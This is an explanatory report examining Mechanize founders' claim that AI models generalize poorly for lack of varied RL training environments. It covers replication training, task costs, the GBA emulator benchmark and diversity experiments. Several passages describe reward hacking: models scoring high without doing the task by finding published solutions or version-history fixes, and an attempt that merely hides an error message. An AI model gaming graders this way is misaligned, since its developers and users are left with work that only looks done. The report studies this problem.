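# Mechanize, Epoch AI and the claim that AI generalizes poorly for lack of training environments

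## The authors and their claim that poor generalization is a data problem

Mechanize is a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI laboratories train their models. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, were previously researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that measures how capable AI models are. In essays they published in 2025, they argued that models generalize poorly, meaning they cope badly with work unlike their training, because the training tasks are too few, too simple and too alike. They claim that a shortage of data limits generalization and that current learning methods are good enough.

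Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) started from what they called a paradox in *How to fully automate software engineering*. By May 2025, AI models outdid most human software engineers on narrow coding tasks, but an engineer who gave one a real project had to supervise it closely. Other writers call this jaggedness, meaning that a model is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The relevant skills tend to go together in people, so someone who does well in programming contests is often a good engineer too, but they are less closely linked in models. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting was perhaps the best model at contest problems in the spring of 2025, but not the best at helping people write code.

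### How a model learns from graded tasks

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more probable next time. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text contains the answers. A pretrained model has learned a lot about how people write and repair software, but it has not yet had to repair any itself.

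Reinforcement learning (RL) adds that practice. Suppose a billing program crashes on invoices dated 29 February. The developers put a copy of the program into an RL environment, a simulated setting with the files, a command line and any other tools the job needs, and tell the model to fix the crash. The model makes eight attempts, each on a fresh copy. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. One changes the date-handling code, while another only hides the error message. A grader, here a set of automatic tests, then gives each attempt a 1 if the program works and a 0 if it does not.

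If two of the eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. In one common method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. It then adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable. Over many tasks and rounds, the behavior that earns high scores becomes more common.

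If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing and the developers have wasted the computing power. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is above 99% at p = 0.5 but about 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. A useful task therefore has to be one that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and it loses its value as the model improves. This is also why Erdil and colleagues want training for an occupation to begin with examples from human professionals. A model that has first imitated them will succeed often enough to give RL successes to reinforce.

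The procedure rewards only performance on the training tasks. A model trained on thousands of small software repairs with ready-made tests may become excellent at them but remain poor at planning how to replace a database.

### The company and its customers

Besiroglu and Erdil met through a chat group for Metaculus, a forecasting website, when Besiroglu was doing graduate research in economics at Cambridge and Erdil was a computer science undergraduate in Ankara. Besiroglu told Patel that he later worked at MIT, disliked its bureaucracy, and started Epoch AI with Jaime Sevilla and others shortly before ChatGPT's release. Erdil joined as an early collaborator. Epoch AI is separate from Mechanize and has not adopted the thesis of Mechanize's founders.

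Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. They said it would produce virtual work environments, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for measuring models) and training data, with the aim of automating the whole economy. They thought the obstacles were that models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and could not carry out long plans without going astray. They measured the potential market by total wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

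Mechanize describes itself as a software company that sells RL environments to the leading AI laboratories and does not train models itself. A laboratory that accepts its founders' diagnosis therefore has a reason to buy its product. Patel, who interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil at length at the launch, is an investor in the company and disclosed it. These financial interests are a reason to look harder at the places where the founders rely on analogy, though they don't make the diagnosis wrong.

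In August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize's people and technology, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026), which drew on a report by Business Insider. Google would hire some of the roughly 35 staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology, and Mechanize would remain an independent company. Earlier that year Mechanize said it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million.

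Business Insider reported on 12 September that the deal went through. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed the details. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind from August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue its other business. The final price is unclear. Sina describes the financial terms as public, but the only sum it gives for the deal is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks.

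Google's interest is reasonable evidence that good coding environments, and people who can build them, were scarce. The Next Web attributed much of the environments' value to the grader, which has to be fair, consistent and hard for a model to cheat. But a laboratory that only wanted a better coding model would have had the same reason to pay, whether or not the skill carried over to other work.

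### The argument of May 2025

The case that Erdil and colleagues made in May 2025 comes down to five steps.

1. Today's learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain. Models train on more computing power and data than a person has in a lifetime, and still lack abilities that ordinary engineers have.
2. Past progress came from scale. Methods that apply huge amounts of computing power to search and learning beat methods that people designed by hand, and pretraining on huge text collections gave models a general ability to pick up new tasks.
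3. The internet supplied that text for free. It was enough for language, but not for competent agents, meaning models that carry out extended work on their own.
4. RL could supply the missing experience, but the environments of 2025 are too crude and offer too few tasks and tools.
5. As environments become richer and more diverse, RL will therefore produce models with general abilities as agents. In time these models will learn on the job from their own successes and failures, with no need for a custom environment.

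To show how limited the environments were, the authors ask the reader to imagine learning software engineering without internet access or virtual machines (simulated computers on which engineers can safely try things out), and with no more than two colleagues at a time. The connection between models and Slack, a workplace chat program, did not support search. Grading was also an obstacle. A test suite can check whether a change to a program works, but it is far harder to score automatically whether the code will be easy to maintain in two years, or whether an agent has understood a customer who cannot fully specify what he wants. RL cannot strengthen these abilities without a way to grade them.

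An example that Erdil gave Patel offers some support for the claim that text alone does not teach agency. Anthropic's Claude was playing *Pokémon Red* and stayed stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon. The internet is full of advice about this game, and Erdil thought that a player stuck in the same cave could probably ask Claude for help and get a decent answer. So Claude had the information but did not act on it. This is a single anecdote, and though practice in more games might have fixed this, so might a better way of connecting what a model has read with how it acts.

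The authors grant that the algorithms are far less efficient than the brain, yet they write that poor generalization from RL is "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". These statements are compatible only if the thesis is about the remedy. A learner's performance depends on computing power, data and algorithms together, and a surplus of one can offset a deficit in another, as when a person with a poor memory learns a language by practicing for longer. On this reading, the authors claim that supplying more and better tasks will work sooner than waiting for an algorithm as efficient as the brain. That is an empirical bet about how far data can make up for inefficient algorithms, and at what cost. The bet could fail even if steps 1 to 4 are all true.

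There is a second gap, between coverage and transfer. Suppose developers add environments for database work, customer interviews and security reviews, and models then improve at all three. That would be commercially valuable and make models look less jagged, but these tasks would now be in the training set. The gains would not show that models had become better at a fourth kind of work they had not been trained on. Erdil and colleagues expect such transfer, because they think enough variety makes a general skill the easiest way to score well. In May, they supported this with the precedent of pretraining. Experiments that vary the training tasks and then test models on unfamiliar ones are a better guide, and this report discusses them later.

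### Text from 1980, and the lesson of AlphaGo Zero

As a precedent, Erdil and colleagues ask the reader to imagine training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on all the text available in 1980. Even with enough computing power, there would not have been nearly enough text. They say automating software engineering faced the same problem in 2025.

The comparison makes sense only if "available" means machine-readable, because the libraries of 1980 held an enormous amount of print. That reading suits the authors' argument rather well. Office workers have many skills that nobody has recorded in a form a model can train on, much as the libraries held books that no computer could read. The thought experiment also shows that a good method with ample computing power can still fail for lack of data, so an observer in 1980 who gave up on the method after seeing it fail would have been wrong.

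The 1980 example can't show that agents in 2025 had a working method and lacked only data. We know that GPT-4's method works with enough text because somebody later ran it with enough text. Nobody had a corresponding result for agents in 2025, and whether one was possible was the question in dispute. The example can also be read as showing an algorithms problem, since a child learns to speak from far less language than a computer could have stored in 1980, and a learner as efficient as a child would not have needed the internet. Whether GPT-4's imagined failure counts as a data problem or an algorithms problem depends on which of the two we hold fixed.

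Six weeks later, in *Sweatshop data is over*, the founders (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) added a historical comparison between AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They note that AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They name training data as the main difference.

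This is a convincing warning against scaling up computing power on a narrow task, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of generalization, because the two systems differed in nearly everything else. AlphaGo Zero took in board positions and produced moves, so it could not have produced a sentence however well it generalized. It learned from wins and losses, with a search through possible continuations, whereas GPT-3 learned by predicting text. A clean test would change the data and keep the learning method the same. Three months earlier, Besiroglu himself had told Patel that training AlphaZero, a close successor of AlphaGo Zero, on text to make it general "just wouldn't really have worked", and that new capabilities require rethinking how people train models. If he was right, the data were not the only reason GPT-3 could write essays and AlphaGo Zero could not.

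GPT-3 also got its breadth from text, which costs little to copy and needs no grader. The founders want the same breadth from RL, where somebody has to build each situation and decide what counts as success. Besiroglu and colleagues write that AI companies could once pay contractors a few dollars an hour to label images or text. Teaching a model to do the whole job of an infrastructure engineer requires environments that test whether the systems it builds survive faults, resist attack and grow with demand. They think only full-time specialists can build these environments, and that each will take months. They also expected RL on checkable problems to produce models that can prove theorems and solve hard puzzles but aren't ready for work whose quality is harder to verify. Their later proposal of replication training, in which models rebuild existing software, is partly an attempt to get varied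 tasks more cheaply.

### Erdil's earlier explanation

Five months before the May essay, and before Mechanize existed, Erdil published a different explanation of AI's uneven abilities in Epoch AI's newsletter. It builds on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers but can hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement (quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*).

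Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so their brain has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems had already used at least that much computation in training, and far more data than a person receives. Erdil reasoned that if these systems still fell short of people, the brain must have better algorithms.

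The brain does not have better algorithms for everything, though. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, on which survival depends, and very little time to improve algebra. Erdil therefore expected AI to catch up first on skills that natural selection had improved least and for which training data were plentiful. He called this explanation speculative, and it is hard to test because nobody can directly measure how much selection a skill has undergone.

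Much of this fits the later essay. In both, AI algorithms are worse than the brain's, but data can make up the difference. However, in December 2024 Erdil listed software engineering among the jobs that AI would automate early because training data were abundant, citing the code-sharing site GitHub. In May 2025 he and his co-authors compared the data available for the same profession to the text available in 1980. One can reconcile the two claims by distinguishing finished code, which GitHub has in quantity, from situations in which a model can act and be graded, which it mostly lacks. Still, the emphasis has shifted. In December Erdil expected better algorithms to help close the remaining gap, along with better datasets and synthetic data, but by May he and his co-authors were proposing environments as the remedy.

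The evolutionary account also makes the later thesis harder to defend. Solving contest problems and maintaining a large program are both recent activities, so their age cannot explain why models do well at the first and badly at the second. Evolution could still explain the difference if maintenance draws on older skills, such as keeping to a goal through interruptions. Erdil told Patel that animals already have many of the capabilities a worker needs, including the pursuit of long-term goals. In that case, agency is one of the skills that have been evolving longest and in which the brain's algorithms have their greatest lead. More data might still overcome that lead, but it would take much more than for a skill as recent as chess.

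### How long the founders expected it to take

In April 2025, Patel asked when AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does. Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu said his own estimate was earlier by five years or 20%, which comes to about 2040. Both dates were late by the standards of people working on AI in San Francisco.

Besiroglu explained them with a rough count. Over the previous ten years, AI had gained about three large capabilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. The computing power used in the largest training runs had meanwhile grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, a factor of one to ten billion. That is one new capability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude. He named three that might still be missing: coherence over very long tasks, autonomy, and a full grasp of images and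 other media. At one every three years, these would take nine years. But he thought computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before it consumed a sizable share of world output, and at the earlier rate that would be enough for only one of the three.

This calculation depends mostly on computing power and hardly at all on environments. The May essay is easier to reconcile with the late dates than its confident diagnosis might suggest, because Erdil and colleagues define full automation very strictly, as the point at which technology companies no longer need anyone with engineering expertise. They thought this might happen only after AI had taken over much other office work.

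Besiroglu also told Patel that he would change his mind substantially if a model could download an arbitrary game and play it through to the end, provided the game was released after the model's training data ended and had no tutorials. No one building environments could have prepared the model for that particular game, so finishing it would be a fair test of whether practice on other tasks had carried over.

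## Replication training, the amount of it needed and its cost

In June 2025 the founders of Mechanize proposed using existing software to make the many new tasks that models may need to practice on. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that developers pretrain language models on books, articles and forum posts that people wrote for other reasons, rather than on text written for pretraining. They think RL can draw on existing programs in the same way.

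The title refers to GPT-3's ability to do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Earlier models needed separate training for each task. The authors expect RL across thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect.

### How a replication task works

Suppose the developers pick a command-line tool that encrypts files.

1. They keep a working copy of the tool as the reference.
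2. They write a detailed specification of its commands, file formats, algorithm and error messages.
3. The model receives the specification and writes its own version of the tool.
4. The grader runs both versions on the same inputs, including awkward ones such as an empty file, and compares the outputs.
5. The training program reinforces the choices that led to a match, as in any other RL task.

The correct output is whatever the reference program produces, so grading doesn't require judging the code. Mechanize suggests starting with simple tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games. It hopes that rebuilding a 10,000-line program will teach a model to read long instructions accurately, follow them exactly, fix its own mistakes, maintain quality over work that would take a person a month, and not stop at a version that only looks finished.

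Barnett and colleagues describe the grading as all or nothing, since the new version either behaves identically or does not. This would be a problem for large programs, because a first attempt will rarely match the original everywhere, and a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, compared command-line rebuilds of the card games *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro* with the originals. In the *Slay the Spire* rebuild, the tester could reach and beat the final boss, with some cheats to save time, and found most of the play similar to the real game. But some bonuses were missing and others had been added. In the *Balatro* rebuild, the player could not look through the full deck or see how much each card added to the score. A strict grader would give both rebuilds a zero, so large replication tasks need partial credit.

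Mechanize acknowledges that writing good tests takes a lot of engineering, and that engineers seldom have to copy a program exactly, except in jobs such as moving it to another language or replacing an old system. It also doubts that replication training would be enough to automate all work, because the resulting models might complete complex projects from a precise design but still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. This is a large concession, since in a replication task somebody has already decided what the program should do, and much of an engineer's job is to work that out with people who aren't sure what they want.

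### Rebuilding the Game Boy Advance

In May 2026, Mechanize published a detailed example, *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026). A model has to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld Nintendo console, from scratch in the programming language Rust. An emulator is a program that imitates a console so that its games run on another computer. GBA Eval is a benchmark, but Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu treat benchmarks and RL environments as nearly interchangeable and say it resembles their work for AI laboratories.

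The reference is Mesen2, an open-source emulator known for its accuracy. Epoch AI, which also publishes the benchmark's results, describes three kinds of test:

- Replay tests feed the same recorded button presses to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, and compare the pictures frame by frame. They count for most of the score.
- Procedural tests run programs that exercise particular parts of the hardware.
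- Audio tests compare the sound.

Replay works because the console has no clock and no analog controls, so the same button presses at the same moments in the same game always produce the same pictures. Yang and colleagues left out the few games whose cartridges had extra hardware, such as a solar sensor. Most software is harder to compare. A website's output may depend on the time, the network and other users, so two correct versions can differ, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

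The models have 24 hours to write an emulator. Stephen Yang, the engineer behind the benchmark, described the results in Mechanize's 2026 staff discussion, *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*. The models' emulators usually start a game well but do badly once play begins. Models may send any button presses to the reference emulator and observe the result, but most never press a button in their own tests. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes get past the start menu. None of the models plays the games, so they miss bugs that a player would find.

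Erdil added that fixing the obvious bugs leaves others that appear once in a million frames, then once in ten million. Developers of real emulators find these over years by playing games and reading users' reports. The example supports part of the founders' case. Models had a perfect reference to consult but failed because they did not test their work as a user would, and practice with a replay grader would reward them for such testing.

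### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice RL would involve if laboratories spent as much computing power on it as they do on pretraining. They measure it in task-time, the time people would need to do the same tasks. Their starting point is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, which by their account trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes each:

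600,000 × 5 minutes = 3,000,000 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

Mechanize estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and that a run on the scale of pretraining would use 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. The task-time would grow by the same factor, from about 6 years to about 6,000. Mechanize gives 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

The task-time grows a thousandfold only if everything else stays the same. If a laboratory makes four times as many attempts at each task, the same computing power covers a quarter of the task-time. A larger model has a similar effect, because each token takes more computation. The authors say they have little data on how many attempts future runs will make or how often they will repeat a task.

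The result estimates how much practice the computing budget would allow, not how much a model needs before it generalizes. The estimate of that need relies on a comparison with GPT-3, whose 300 billion tokens of training text would take people tens of thousands of years to write (about 21,000 years at 20 words a minute without a break). GPT-3 became general with roughly that much text, but a year of graded software work may teach a model much more or much less than a year of writing.

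All these figures are in round-the-clock years of 8,760 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the totals in working years are 4.4 times as large. DeepSeek-R1's problems come to 25 working years, the thousandfold increase comes to 25,000, and the rounded figure of 10,000 round-the-clock years comes to about 44,000.

This affects the authors' comparison with Windows Server 2008, the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and Red Hat Linux 7.1, which they put at around 10,000 years of human effort each. Such estimates normally count working years. If these do, the training tasks would contain as much work as three or four such projects, not one, as the authors suggest. The comparison would still hold to within a factor of ten, which is all they claim, but supplying the tasks would take more work than it implies.

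### What a task is worth

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), the founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu value computing power at what a laboratory could earn by selling it. Their example is xAI's Grok 4, which cost customers $15 per million output tokens. They had seen attempts at advanced RL tasks average about 100,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's count, the length of such attempts was growing fivefold a year, so the founders expected an average of half a million tokens within a year.

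500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses = $2,400 over the life of the task

With 100,000 tokens, the lifetime cost is $480, so they thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task. An error in any input changes the result proportionally. For example, using 16 attempts instead of 64 reduces the $2,400 to $600.

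Erdil and colleagues derive the price of a task from the cost of computing by treating data and computing power as complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Suppose a laboratory buys a task for $100 and spends $2,400 training on it. Paying $500 for a better task raises the total from $2,500 to $2,900, or 16%, and is worthwhile if the model learns at least 16% more. If the computing cost only $50, the same improvement would raise the total from $150 to $550, and the laboratory might do better to buy more cheap tasks. So it makes sense to pay more for a task as attempts at it become longer and more expensive. Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

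The reasoning explains why spending on tasks and spending on computing should rise together, but not what the ratio between them should be. For example, a laboratory could sensibly spend one dollar on tasks for every ten on computing and then double both.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expected a similar ratio. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he guessed that a long attempt costs between 10 cents and $1 and that a laboratory makes 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's figures imply 320 attempts, well within this range, so he and Mechanize disagree mostly about the price of each attempt.

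Greenblatt later agreed with the direction of Mechanize's argument but thought it overstated spending on the average environment within a year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He expected many training tasks to be small and noted that customers can easily pay three times what the computing costs the company. The founders could answer that a laboratory gives up the selling price of any tokens it uses for training, but this is true only if customers would have bought those tokens. Greenblatt also thought companies could expand their computing faster than their supply of environments, because an established industry already sells computing. A reader objected that attempts at hard software tasks often run to millions of tokens, and Greenblatt accepted that his estimate and Mechanize's are much closer for the hardest tasks.

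In early 2026, prices were lower than the forecast. Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder said $20,000 would be "rare but possible". The top of that range was already close to the forecast, about seven months before the forecast period ended. The simulated software can cost extra. A replica of a website costs about $20,000 and a good replica of Slack about $300,000, so a Slack replica that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task.

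Later figures are for whole companies or budgets. AfterQuery, which sells training data, was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. Forbes estimates that six Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though this covers more than RL environments. Demand has clearly grown, but buyers could be purchasing more tasks at the old price.

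In August 2025 Mechanize's founders predicted that laboratories would prefer quality to quantity when buying training tasks, but the company's own staff gave some evidence against this in the 2026 discussion. Yang said that because RL needs so many tasks, laboratories want cheap ones in very large quantities, and pay more per task for the private benchmarks they use to compare versions of a model. Erdil explained that a training run may use a task only a couple of times, whereas researchers run a trusted benchmark constantly. Here the complements argument favors expensive benchmarks.

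### Enormous volume and handmade tasks

The two essays are hard to reconcile. In June the founders wanted an immense supply of tasks, which existing software would make possible. In August they expected laboratories to switch from tasks made by programs or low-paid contractors to tasks that specialists make one by one.

Mechanize describes the handmade approach in a guide for job applicants. One engineer is responsible for each task, from the idea to the finished grader, and needs about a week. The engineer mostly directs AI coding agents rather than writing code, and spends most of the time checking the grader, which usually combines automatic tests with written criteria for an AI judge. The tests are reliable but require very prescriptive instructions. The judge is more flexible, though it may give the same work different scores.

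Engineers read many failed attempts to check that the model is at fault. Mechanize likes tasks that the model fails by making an important design decision without consulting the people affected, and rejects those it fails because the grader requires a particular name that the model had no way of knowing. Many of these tasks involve simulated colleagues or an existing program's conventions, so they go well beyond replication.

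The table gives a rough estimate, which is not Mechanize's own, of how many such tasks 10,000 years of task-time would require. It assumes the $2,400 price, one engineer-week per task and 48 working weeks a year.

| Time a person would need per task | Number of tasks | Cost of buying them | Work needed to build them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 11 million | $26 billion | 230,000 engineer-years |
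| One week (40 hours) | 2.2 million | $5.3 billion | 46,000 engineer-years |
| One month (160 hours) | 550,000 | $1.3 billion | 11,000 engineer-years |

Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, according to Barber and Denain, so only the month-long tasks would have a total cost near a realistic budget. Even those would take more than 300 years to build at this pace if all of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff worked on them. The price of $2,400 per task is also doubtful, because an engineer who costs $200,000 a year costs about $4,200 a week, so a seller would need at least two buyers for each task. Attempts at month-long tasks would also use far more than 500,000 tokens, which by the founders' reasoning calls for a higher price.

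Long tasks therefore reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Automating task creation would have to resolve the rest, and Mechanize says AI already helps make tasks. Replication should make this automation easier because the existing program supplies the right answers, although grading can still take a lot of care, as GBA Eval shows.

Fully automatic methods already produce tasks in large numbers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes one that turns past changes to public programs into repair tasks. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) The method starts with 450,000 proposed changes and keeps those with suitable tests, including at least one that fails before the change and passes after it, which leaves about 21,000 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Building that many at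 Mechanize's pace would have taken 35 people almost 15 years.

Erdil thinks such tasks can do harm. Programmers attach tests to a change to catch later breakages, and these tests may depend on details missing from the description, such as the internal label of a text box. A model that trains on many unfair tasks learns to guess what the tests will check and to neglect everything else. In the staff discussion, Erdil gave the example of a pop-up window that works in a simple test but closes and loses the user's text when they select it and release the mouse outside the window. This explanation for sloppy code is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells an alternative to such tasks.

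Other people in the industry share the concern about quality. Those who spoke to Barber and Denain most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model may search for a published solution, or find the fix it is supposed to make in a program's version history. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through such histories. Replication tasks need particular protection because the program the model has to rebuild may be available online.

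Volume alone is also not enough because tasks can be too hard for the model to learn from. Several people Barber and Denain consulted wanted a model to succeed at a new task in at least 2–3% of attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 15% in a group of eight attempts and 73% in a group of 64. Larger groups make hard tasks usable, but they also multiply the cost of training on a bad task.

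### Whether better environments would bring a sudden jump

Greenblatt agreed that better environments would matter a great deal but did not expect them to push AI progress above its existing trend. He argued in the Redwood Research essay that companies had already been improving their environments, and that this probably produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is made up of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones.

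The history of OpenAI's models fits this account. Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that the company's gains over 18 months came from RL and other post-training. If so, the trend that Greenblatt wanted to extend already included a large expansion of RL.

One reply is that companies had bought mostly poor environments and had yet to see what good ones could do. Greenblatt answered that the extra effort to build good ones would have to come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. Progress would accelerate only if good environments were both neglected and much more valuable than those projects, and he saw little public evidence for that in 2025. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that broke the trend, one of them the start of large-scale pretraining on text. The founders' "GPT-3 moment" would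 have to be another. Even without such a moment, the founders could be right that environments are the main thing holding models back, because environments might improve only gradually.

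## Whether more varied environments make models more general

Mechanize's thesis can be tested by training two copies of a base model with the same computing power, one in a few similar environments and the other in many varied ones. If the thesis is right, the second copy should do better at kinds of work that neither was trained on. Higher scores on familiar work wouldn't count as evidence for the thesis, and neither would gains from longer training.

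None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions. Most also use models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

### Training in a single environment

Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI laboratories, found that training a model in one environment improved its performance in others. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, where a model does customer support with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records. Surge trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. On 150 other tasks from the same shop, the model's pass rate rose from 25% to 37%. The model also improved at customer service for a different retailer and on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks, including grading coursework and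 managing servers, across 32 applications.

The experiment has only one environment, so it doesn't test variety between environments. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gain to the shop's realism, its diverse tasks and its expert-written grading criteria, but they did not train a model in a cruder shop for comparison. Any practice with tools might have produced some of the gain.

Researchers at Meta saw transfer to other tasks from training in a much more limited environment. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to fix bugs reported on GitHub. The model read the report and the relevant files, then wrote a change without running any code. The grader measured how closely the text matched the change the developers had accepted.

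Wei and colleagues report improvement on five kinds of task outside the training: writing short functions, using software libraries, predicting what code does, mathematics and general knowledge. However, the library scores did not change. The gains in predicting what code does were large, at 11 and 14 points on two tests. The mathematics score rose by 10.5 points under strict marking but by only 2.8 when the markers also accepted another common answer format, so most of the gain under strict marking came from following the requested layout.

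Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), another group at Meta, found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that RL in one environment usually made a model worse in others. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and four text environments: household chores, a science laboratory, a shopping site and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They first had the model imitate examples from every environment except Sokoban, then trained it by RL in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. All 12 resulting scores were lower than before RL.

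The table compares tests that resemble the training with tests that are further from it.

| Training | Test | Distance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer shop (Mehta and colleagues) | Customer service for another retailer | Near | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Computer shop | Long tasks in 32 applications | Distant | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Bug fixing (Wei and colleagues) | Writing short functions | Near | 76.2% | 79.9% |
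| Bug fixing | Mathematics, lenient marking | Distant | 70.9% | 73.7% |
| Household chores (Liu and colleagues) | Science laboratory | Near | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Household chores | Shopping site | Distant | 38.3% | 30.5% |

Household chores and laboratory work involve much the same handling of objects, yet training on chores cut the model's laboratory score almost in half. Training on Sokoban, which resembles no real job, did less damage. Liu and colleagues think a model keeps more of its other skills when its training environment gives it more information and requires longer plans, and that realism matters less. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this.

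They did test the part about information. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as a monitor in the house showing a shopping page. Combined scores in the other environments were 6% to 33% higher than after RL without the details, but eight of the nine were still lower than before RL. This fits the founders' complaint that training tasks are too alike, and suggests that some useful variety takes almost no effort to add.

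### More environments, or more variety

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training environments directly. They had GPT-5 write 1,000 small applications, such as shops and travel services, each with a database and tools. A hundred of these cost about $57, whereas a handmade copy of one website costs about $20,000. They used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models in these environments. Training in only 10 environments made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse on outside tests. It did much better with 100 and better still with 526.

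That is the pattern Mechanize would predict, but each environment comes with its own tasks, so the larger sets probably contained more tasks as well as more variety. The tests also resembled the training, since all of them involved calling tools. On one test, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on the simplest tasks and only 1 point on the hardest. Wang and colleagues infer that performance on hard tasks depends on the abilities the model already has.

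*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) went further, training on up to 1,978 environments. As the number rose from zero, the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500. The scores at zero match those of the untrained model, so the rise includes whatever gain any training would have produced. The training began by having the model imitate 40,000 examples from a stronger model. About half of the rise came from a single web search test, on which the score rose from 7% to 47%. If the curve for handmade environments also flattens, each additional environment will improve the model less for the same cost.

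In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing variety with a fixed amount of data. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B on 12,000 examples and widened the range of tools from one specialist field to four. They trained another version only on web research with two tools, and increased its examples from 12,000 to 48,000. The version trained on 12,000 varied examples did better on unfamiliar tests than the one trained on 48,000 narrow examples. Adding narrow examples also lowered some of the scores.

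This is good evidence that variety can matter more than volume, with two qualifications. First, the comparison trained models to imitate a stronger model rather than with RL. When Chen and colleagues added RL, it raised the average score by 4.6 points for models trained in one field and 5.6 points for those trained in four, so variety made RL only slightly more useful. Second, some of the unfamiliar tests are about finance and medicine, two of the four fields in the varied training, so part of the advantage may come from having trained on those subjects rather than from generalizing to new ones.

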